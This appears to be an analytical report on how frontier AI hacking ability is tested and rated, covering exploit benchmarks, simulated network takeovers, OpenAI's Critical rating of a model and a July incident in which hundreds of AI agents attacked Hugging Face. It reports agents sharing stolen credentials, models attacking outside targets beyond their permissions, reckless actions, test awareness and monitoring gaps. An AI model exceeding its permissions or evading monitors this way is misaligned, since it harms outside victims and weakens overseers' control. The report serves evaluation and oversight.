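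None of these thresholds specifies whether the combined ability of a group of agents counts. OpenAI's thresholds refer to what "the model" can do. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI still described GPT-5.6 Sol as High. That rating may well be correct, since only a small share of the agents ran on Sol and using exposed credentials is hardly a novel strategy. But a developer that tests its agents one at a time could rate a model below Critical even if a few hundred copies working together would reach that threshold.

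## How developers and governments test for autonomous hacking ability

OpenAI's novel-attack test is whether a model can devise and carry out an attack on a hardened target without human help. Because a developer cannot let the model attack a real target, such as a hospital, it sets substitute tasks and must then argue that the results are evidence of how the model would perform against real targets.

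Suppose a developer fears that an untrained person could use its model to disable a water company's computers. The developer reaches a rating in five steps.

1. It writes a threat model, which specifies who might do the harm, by what means and to whom.
2. It chooses proxy tasks that need the same abilities, such as exploiting flaws in programs like those a water company runs.
3. It works on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most the model can do, for example by switching off refusals and supplying better tools.
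4. It records a score, say 40 tasks out of 100.
5. People judge whether 40 out of 100 means that the water company is in danger.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out most of this reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and railway engineers have long used such arguments. The template is useful mainly because it exposes assumptions. To support the claim "the model is bad at finding flaws" with the claim "the model failed our flaw-finding tasks", a developer must also defend the assumption that the tasks and conditions resemble the real world. The template also has a place for "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support the claim.

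### From single puzzles to whole networks

In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The UK's AISI grades its tasks from non-expert to expert level. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks a year later. But the model is told that there is a flag to find, and even the expert tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines.

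Exploit benchmarks use flaws from real software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) takes 520 of its 898 tasks from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers and 193 from the Linux kernel. The agent receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, the agent must submit the flag, and an AI judge must confirm from the record of the agent's work that it used the intended flaw. OpenAI left out this judge in July, so its scores are not directly comparable with the published ones.

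| Model | Tasks solved, out of 898 | Average minutes spent per task, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 102 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 118 |

These scores are for targets with standard defences switched off. With the defences on, success rates were substantially lower but not zero. The benchmark's creators later estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. If so, Mythos Preview solved between 25% and 29% of the possible tasks, compared with its raw score of 17%. Total scores also don't show which kinds of task each model is better at. GPT-5.5 came second overall but solved 22 of the Linux tasks, against 12 for Mythos Preview.

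ExploitGym supplies the flaw, so it does not test whether a model can find one. ExploitBench does not test this either. It measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit "given a vulnerability", according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Neither benchmark can therefore show whether a model meets OpenAI's zero-day test. FrontierCyber, a suite from the security firm Irregular, comes closer. It gives the model a goal to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw or prescribed route, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

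A cyber range is a simulated network that the model must work through, planning the attack and recovering when a step fails. AISI's range The Last Ones, for example, imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Ranges resemble an autonomous cyber operation more closely than the other tests do, but most have no staff watching for intruders.

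None of these scores can show that an attack was "novel", so an expert has to read what the model did. AISI's staff did this with their newest range, Zero Energy. They concluded that the most capable models had carried out "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Expert review is slow, and hard to do in full when the records are as long as those from July. Experts may also disagree about what counts as original.

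Other methods provide less evidence of what a model can do alone. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists quizzes on security knowledge, uplift studies, and expert forecasts of a model's effect on real attacks.

### The same model with better tools

A model's score depends partly on the tools testers give it. The consulting firm Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos succeeded. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm then gave the 15th-ranked model a harness, which is software that surrounds a model and helps it carry out tasks, and that the model matched the leader. A developer that relied on the first ranking would have badly underestimated what the 15th-ranked model could do for anyone who had the same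 harness.

A larger computing budget has a similar effect. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A finding that a model cannot take over a network therefore means that it could not do so within the token limit tested.

A low score can also reflect a lack of effort. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, but it stopped after an average of 14 minutes, although it was allowed two hours. It may have given up early or declined some of the tasks, in which case its score is a poor measure of its ability. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

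### How AISI measures the length of a task

AISI tracks progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a model can complete. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in one of its test suites and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the model's "time horizon", which is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

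In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth per year from a factor of 2.8 to almost 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

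Two other groups have found similar rates. METR's results imply that the horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested offensive hacking with the help of ten professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These results support the upward trend, although Lyptus reports the length of task that models complete half the time, a lower standard than AISI's.

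The exact figures are less reliable, particularly for the newest models. Only six tasks in AISI's suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them. If a model always passes a test's hardest tasks, the test can establish only a minimum for its ability.

AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, which helps in studying how fast they are improving. But it is unsuitable for a threshold, because a criminal or a government could use more tokens.

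### Which models took over a simulated network

AISI's ranges give more direct evidence. The table shows how often each model achieved a complete takeover in 2026. The Cooling Tower range is built around the kind of computers that control industrial machinery.

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
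| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to completion |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, luck could easily explain the difference between three takeovers and six. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had got stuck, and this is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

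The number of steps a model completes is a useful measure alongside complete takeovers, because a model that always fails at the last step is more dangerous than one that fails at the first. The earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, averaged 17. TechInformed adds that the leading American models averaged 28.5, and that later steps are harder because they require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. An average of 17 is therefore less than halfway in difficulty, though it is more than half the steps.

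Zero Energy is a harder range that AISI designed with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The Last Ones contains a deliberate route to takeover, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so the models had to find weaknesses its designers did not know about. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the public versions.

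Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the time of the model's fastest run, not a typical one. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Their starting position was similar to that of an attacker who already had a foothold, but they had no login credentials. The results are therefore strong evidence that the two Astra models can take over a network of this kind from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

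### Arguments from inability

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for models that were still weak at hacking. It sets out how to argue that a model is safe because it could not do serious harm even without safeguards (an inability argument). To keep the argument manageable, they start with the easiest ways to cause harm. One example is a model that lets a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice could. If a model can't provide even that much help, it probably can't do anything worse.

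The argument was reasonable in 2024, and Rodriguez and colleagues could still reach a similar conclusion in 2025. Their team at Google DeepMind studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, sorted them into seven typical patterns and looked for the stages that required the most resources from attackers. They then wrote 50 challenges covering the stages of an attack. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them.

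| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 6 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 0 |

The model succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not carry out a complete attack or significantly help with a high-impact one.

AISI's later results have made both works outdated as descriptions of what the best models can do. Once a developer has seen a model take over a simulated company network, the developer cannot argue that the model is unable to attack a real one. It has to argue that safeguards will prevent the model from doing harm, or that the model will not try. Goemans and colleagues call these control and trustworthiness arguments. They chose an inability argument because it was simpler and better understood.

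The template also has a gap in how it handles new kinds of attack. Goemans and colleagues considered it speculative whether future models would produce any, but thought developers might not foresee them well enough to test for them, and proposed monitoring for them after release. The July attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI had not released, so monitoring that starts at release would have started too late.

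The idea of testing each stage of an attack has remained more relevant than the scores. Rodriguez and colleagues criticized most evaluations for concentrating on exploiting flaws and neglecting how well a model avoids detection or keeps its access. AISI's cyber ranges still mostly leave out these abilities.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

Testers can show that a model has a capability more easily than they can show that it lacks it. If a model takes over a network once without cheating, it is able to take over that network. Failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also have had bad luck, poor tools or too little time.

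Statistics can only deal with the luck. Suppose a model fails in all of 30 independent attempts, and let *p* be its true chance of success on each. The probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>. To find the highest rate that the result does not rule out at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095

A model that never succeeded in 30 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 9.5%. More attempts lower this upper limit, but slowly.

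| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Thesis9 gives a median cost of about $168 per takeover of Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, the 2,995 attempts in the last row would cost about half a million dollars, and they would rule out success on only one network.

Conversely, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at the same level of confidence. Twelve runs are therefore enough to show that a model usually succeeds at a task, but far too few to show that it almost never does.

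All these figures assume that attempts are independent and conditions stay the same. If every attempt fails because the testers forgot to install a tool, 30 failures are no more informative than one. The calculation also doesn't cover a later user with a better harness. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A developer that wants to rule out a capability needs to vary the tools and prompts, not just repeat the same test.

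A model can pass a test without having the capability being tested. It may have seen the answer in training, or reached the flag by a route that required no hacking ability, which is why ExploitGym has a judge. A success also shows ability only under conditions like those of the test. In April, AISI therefore described Mythos Preview as able to attack small, weakly defended company networks to which the model already had access.

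### What one agent cannot show about a group

An attack that never succeeds in testing may still succeed when many agents attempt it. Suppose a single agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking into a particular network. A developer that runs 30 tests will see no successes about 97% of the time and may well conclude that the model is harmless. But if 1,200 such agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%, and an attacker may need only one success.

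The calculation changes if the agents share what they find. Suppose an attack has five stages, and each agent gets one try at each stage, with a 10% chance of passing it. An agent working alone has to pass all five, so its chance of completing the attack is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000. If the agents share everything, the group passes a stage as soon as any one of them does, and all of them can start on the next.

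| Number of agents | Chance of success if they work separately | Chance of success if they share every finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 97% |
| 1,200 | 1.2% | Almost 100% |

This is an extreme case because it assumes every finding is equally useful to everybody. The credentials the July agents shared came close to this.

Sharing can also hold a group back, because agents that read the same messages can adopt the same mistaken idea, as the July agents did about the scorer. In that case, 1,200 agents no longer amount to 1,200 independent attempts. A group also uses far more computing power than a single agent. Testers would have to compare the group with one agent that has the same total computing budget and can keep notes between attempts to find out whether cooperation itself helps.

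Developers need to test isolated agents separately from groups of agents that can communicate. If agents pass answers to one another during a test that is supposed to isolate them, one discovery may be counted hundreds of times, and the score no longer measures what a single agent can do.

### Tests that are too easy, and tests that are dangerous

Testers are running out of tests that the best models fail. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it.

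The best models have also become much better at ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks in the original study, published in May. By August, OpenAI had identified only 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, which means at least one model had solved each of the other 700. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second pools many models and attempts and may include flags that agents got by cheating. Even so, with so few tasks left unsolved, the benchmark may soon be unable to distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one.

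The lack of defenders is harder to fix than a shortage of difficult tasks. The Last Ones does not penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms in a real company, so a clumsy attack scores as well as a stealthy one. Zero Energy has automated security controls but no team that responds to them. It is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no real users. Such tests probably overstate how well models would do against a well-defended company, but they may be fairly accurate for the many organisations where nobody monitors the network.

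Making a test more realistic can make it more dangerous. Good elicitation means switching off a model's safeguards and encouraging it to hack as well as it can, so a model that escapes from the test is at its most capable and least restrained. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, which suggests that models below the highest threshold can also be hazardous.

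AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy tests. This is safer, but it may understate what the model can do, because a real attacker would have access to public information and tools. Tests on real software carry a different risk. If a model finds a new flaw in a widely used browser and builds a working exploit, that exploit could be used to attack anyone who uses the browser. The testers then have to keep it secret until the browser's developer has released a fix and users have installed it.

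## How OpenAI came to rate a model Critical

In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. By December, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could reach High, the lower of the two cyber levels in its Preparedness Framework. Less than nine months later, it rated a model Critical.

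### The first models rated High

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated High for cyber. The rating led to a dispute about what High required, which Nolan (2026) recounts in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a model rated High is used internally on a large scale. Critics, including the watchdog group the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of leaving these safeguards out. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if strong hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

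That reply was difficult for anyone outside the company to check, because OpenAI had published no threshold for long-range autonomy.

OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating as well. In July, agents running on Sol and on an unreleased research model worked for days on end during the attack on Hugging Face. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the agents clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. He was right about the autonomy, but OpenAI could answer that a benchmark run is not a large-scale internal deployment.

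### Whether the July attack met the Critical definition

Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, critics argued that it had already built a Critical model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the definition. Tyler Johnson thought a plain reading of the definition supported this view. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack did not cross the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company did not answer the question and promised a technical report instead.

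A model is Critical if it passes either the zero-day test or the novel-attack test. The July attack probably did not meet the zero-day test, which requires working exploits for unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. The agents did exploit unknown flaws without human help, but the known attacks involved only a few organisations' systems. The agents also gained some access with stolen credentials rather than exploits. The exploits must also be "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnson acknowledged that this might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the kernel, the core of an operating system.

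The critics have a better case under the novel-attack test, which requires a model to devise and carry out a new strategy against hardened targets, given only a general goal. The agents chose to attack Hugging Face without being given that goal, and they carried out the whole attack themselves. Whether their strategy was novel depends on which part of it one considers. Using exposed passwords is an old method, but hundreds of AI agents recruiting one another and dividing up the work had no obvious precedent.

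Whether the targets were hardened is also debatable. Hugging Face had some protection, since its tools detected the intrusion and most of the agents' actions failed. But a public dataset contained working credentials, and the agents kept administrator access until the next day. OpenAI has since removed "potentially vulnerable shared services" from its own research network and reduced standing privileges, so that network was probably less well protected than the definition requires.

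Both tests refer to what "the model" can do, but about 700 agents took part in the attack. If only a single agent's ability counts, the attack is weak evidence. But anyone with access to a model can run many copies of it, and the victim suffers the same damage however many are involved. OpenAI's own testing also supports counting groups, because it let Astra use up to 64 subagents (agents that a main agent starts and directs) when testing it for the Critical rating. The July agents were less closely connected, because they had separate tasks and found one another by accident. Even so, it seems reasonable to count what they achieved as an ability of the research model, which ran nearly all of them. The attack is much weaker evidence about Sol.

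The critics therefore had an arguable case about the research model, but not as clear a case as a "plain reading" suggests. They would have had a stronger case for treating the model as Critical until tests showed otherwise. OpenAI treated Astra this way two weeks later, saying it could not rule out Critical ability. After the July attack, that ability would have been hard to rule out for the research model too.

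OpenAI took some of the steps that a Critical rating would have required. Immediately after the incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and decided case by case what could resume. It also cut off access to the research model. According to a reporter's notes quoted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman said in Congress that the "rogue model" had been permanently deactivated.

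### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the July attack. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every agent that ran on the model, including during training and testing.

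On 18 August, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and many other Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI later attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, so the Critical threshold did not cause the whole slowdown.

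In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the agent has done and written. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. By comparison, after an alert on 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

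None of this covered the model that attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is a general weakness of matching safeguards to ability. A developer that underrates a model will also protect itself too little while testing it, which is when it would discover the mistake.

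On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, and two days later it released the model.

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI had stopped using its earlier tests for High because they had become too easy. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on harder tests, including two from Irregular.

| Evaluation | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
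|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code, with four attempts at each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in 22 pieces of software inspired by OpenAI's own systems | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Complete 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 86 | 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete 10 long attack scenarios, each at least once | 9 | 6 |

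Astra's best-known result, 100% on ExploitBench, is less informative than it looks because the benchmark uses published flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, and OpenAI suspects that Astra learned about some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra also beat Sol when OpenAI ran an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps agents offline and includes the judge that was missing in July.

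The most relevant evidence came from tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, a target's source code, ordinary research tools and access to the web. They could intervene for safety but could not suggest ideas or tell it where to look. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system in no more than 12 hours.

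These results fit the zero-day test better than anything known from July. Taking over an operating system is the kind of severe exploit that Tyler Johnson thought the definition might require. Nobody guided the research, although someone had to tell Astra to try again on the real browser. Two products are less clearly "many", but Irregular also saw Astra find unknown flaws in phones and cloud databases.

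The hardest term to interpret in OpenAI's definition is "hardened". Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in its most difficult category. OpenAI considered its own browser and operating system hardened, so the two organisations presumably used different standards. Their tests may also have given Astra different amounts of time and computing power. If OpenAI's definition used "hardened" to mean what Irregular calls "fully hardened", Astra might not be Critical. OpenAI used the less demanding meaning, which led to the more cautious rating.

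When OpenAI explained the designation, it described only the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, so it appears to have relied on the zero-day test. Better evidence on the novel-attack test came later, from AISI's Zero Energy range. That range had no defenders, so it is again debatable whether it counts as "hardened".

### Whether OpenAI had to halt

OpenAI did not call a halt after the designation on 1 September, because it had by then concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

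OpenAI can argue that it did what the framework requires in a different order. It restricted work on Astra as soon as it suspected Critical ability, and used the following weeks to build the safeguards. This was safer than continuing as normal until it had proof. The restrictions still allowed smaller-scale training to continue throughout, under stricter controls.

The order also shows a weakness in the commitment. OpenAI must halt when a model reaches Critical, but in practice it decides when to conclude that this has happened. A less careful developer could delay the designation until its safeguards were ready and so never have to stop. A rule that took effect when a developer could no longer rule out Critical ability would prevent this, and would have applied to Astra from 7 August.

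### How OpenAI released Astra

Most customers can use much less hacking ability than Astra has. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported before the release that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

These limits have a large effect. One of OpenAI's tests consists of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. According to OpenAI, Astra completes 2.4% of these requests with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, it fully completes only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, which OpenAI cites as evidence that the programme still blocks work outside its purpose.

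The limits are only useful if users cannot get around them. In a test, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick models into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also uses filters that examine conversations and can block an answer. Four private firms looked for ways past these protections and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with exploits, which it says it has since addressed. More will probably turn up. OpenAI expects some general ways around the protections to exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

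OpenAI also monitors the released model for unauthorised actions, as it does internally, and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent may do harm before the monitor intervenes. For some requests made through OpenAI's API, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop the agent.

OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. It rated both High and gave them the safeguards it had used for their predecessors, so the stricter arrangements apply to Astra and not to the whole GPT-6 family.

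### Whether Astra stays within its limits

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depends partly on Astra being less likely than Sol to exceed its permissions. To test this, OpenAI recreated the conditions of July with the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed other systems within reach as bait. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

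AISI got a less reassuring result when it simulated difficult hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went outside the intended limits and attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it still did so in 2 of 500. Even at the lower rate, about five of 1,200 agents would attack an outside target, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to help hundreds of others.

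Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI does not know how far this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the result is less worrying. The same uncertainty applies to favourable results. Apollo Research found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in up to half of its samples, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

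OpenAI published the AISI and Apollo findings in its system card, but Gooding points out that the launch announcement left out independent findings that made Astra look less well behaved. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The evidence supports the claim that Astra oversteps less often than Sol when its instructions are clear, but a score of zero does not establish that Astra never oversteps.

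### The new Preparedness Framework

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment and to better reflect what future models can do. Axios noted that most of the existing document dates from 2023, when the Critical thresholds described models that nobody had built.

The revised Preparedness Framework had apparently not appeared by mid-November. The clearest sign of what it may contain is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. In it, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a full safety case, and says it is "working on a framework to codify these practices". It isn't clear whether that framework will be the revised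 Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

Adopting this proposal as a rule would change when OpenAI has to justify itself. Under the 2025 framework, the strictest duties begin once someone decides that a model has reached a threshold. Under the proposal, a developer would have to make a safety case before continuing each major run, whatever the model's rating. That would have been useful in July, when the main danger came from a research model that OpenAI had underestimated. But the requirement would do little good unless someone had the power to reject an inadequate safety case.

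### A developer that judges itself

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, chose most of the tests and decided that Astra had reached it. It also decided that its own safeguards were good enough for release. The public has only a summary of the internal report behind that decision, because OpenAI considers some of the details useful to attackers.

The 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had identified part of the problem: the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance. It concluded that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI found that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Without a definition of "sufficiently", it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that the company had broken its promise.

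In OpenAI's favour, it gave its own model the most burdensome rating. It accepted delays and high monitoring costs, and released the model with restrictions that it expects to interrupt some legitimate work. It also let outsiders test Astra and published unfavourable results. OpenAI says that, according to its retrospective tests, the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This offers some reassurance about customers' use of its models, but the July agents were running without those safeguards.

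A Critical rating has drawbacks for OpenAI, but it also advertises how powerful a model is. OpenAI had less to gain from rating the research model Critical, since it never meant to sell that model, which had just embarrassed it. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implied that the research model had not reached that level. *Path to Astra* does not explain why it had not.

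The criticism is therefore weakest on Astra's ability, because Irregular, AISI and OpenAI's experts all found a large advance, and a dispute about "hardened" could only have lowered the rating. The criticism is stronger against OpenAI's judgement of its safeguards, because the company had a commercial reason to find them sufficient and the outside evidence was mixed.

OpenAI has begun to address this. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. In October, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, also from OpenAI, called for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments. In the notes that thezvi quotes, Altman was open to compulsory testing before release, though he said the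 "right version matters a lot".

It matters whether outsiders can test models that a developer does not intend to release. A rule limited to testing before release would have covered Astra, but not the research model that ran most of the agents in July.

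## Why hacking ability alone does not measure the risk of losing control

OpenAI rated Astra Critical because the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. This ability is good evidence of what Astra could do to a hospital's computers on a criminal's orders, but much weaker evidence of whether people could lose control of it. Loss of control also depends on whether Astra would attack anyone without being asked and what it could reach if it tried.

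### Two imagined models

The risk that an agent attacks somebody without permission has three parts: its ability, its propensity (what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do), and the access and permissions that people give it. A rough formula combines them:

expected break-ins = runs with a forbidden system in reach × chance that the agent tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose the invoicing company is choosing between two models. Cedar is an excellent hacker that almost always stays within its permissions. Birch is a mediocre hacker that often exceeds its permissions when a task gets difficult. Each would do 10,000 jobs a year in which it could reach another company's server.

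| | Cedar | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a forbidden server in reach | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the agent tries to break in | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 90% | 10% |
| Expected break-ins a year | 0.09 | 50 |

Cedar might well meet OpenAI's Critical definition, while Birch would probably not reach High. But Birch breaks in about once a week, and Cedar about once every eleven years. A company that used cyber ratings to decide which agent to supervise more closely would wrongly choose Cedar.

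Real models have behaved like Birch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One of them, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that solved only 15 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. A model can also overstep without being hostile. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and its analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that the model is aware of transgressing when it does this.

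The example somewhat understates the value of cyber thresholds. Because Cedar is obedient, the chance that it would try to attack rises to nearly one if a criminal orders it to. A high cyber rating is therefore a good reason for safeguards against misuse, and these can differ between copies of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

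Cedar could also do more damage with each break-in. If each of its rare break-ins did more than about 560 times as much damage as one of Birch's, Cedar would be the more dangerous of the two even without a criminal involved.

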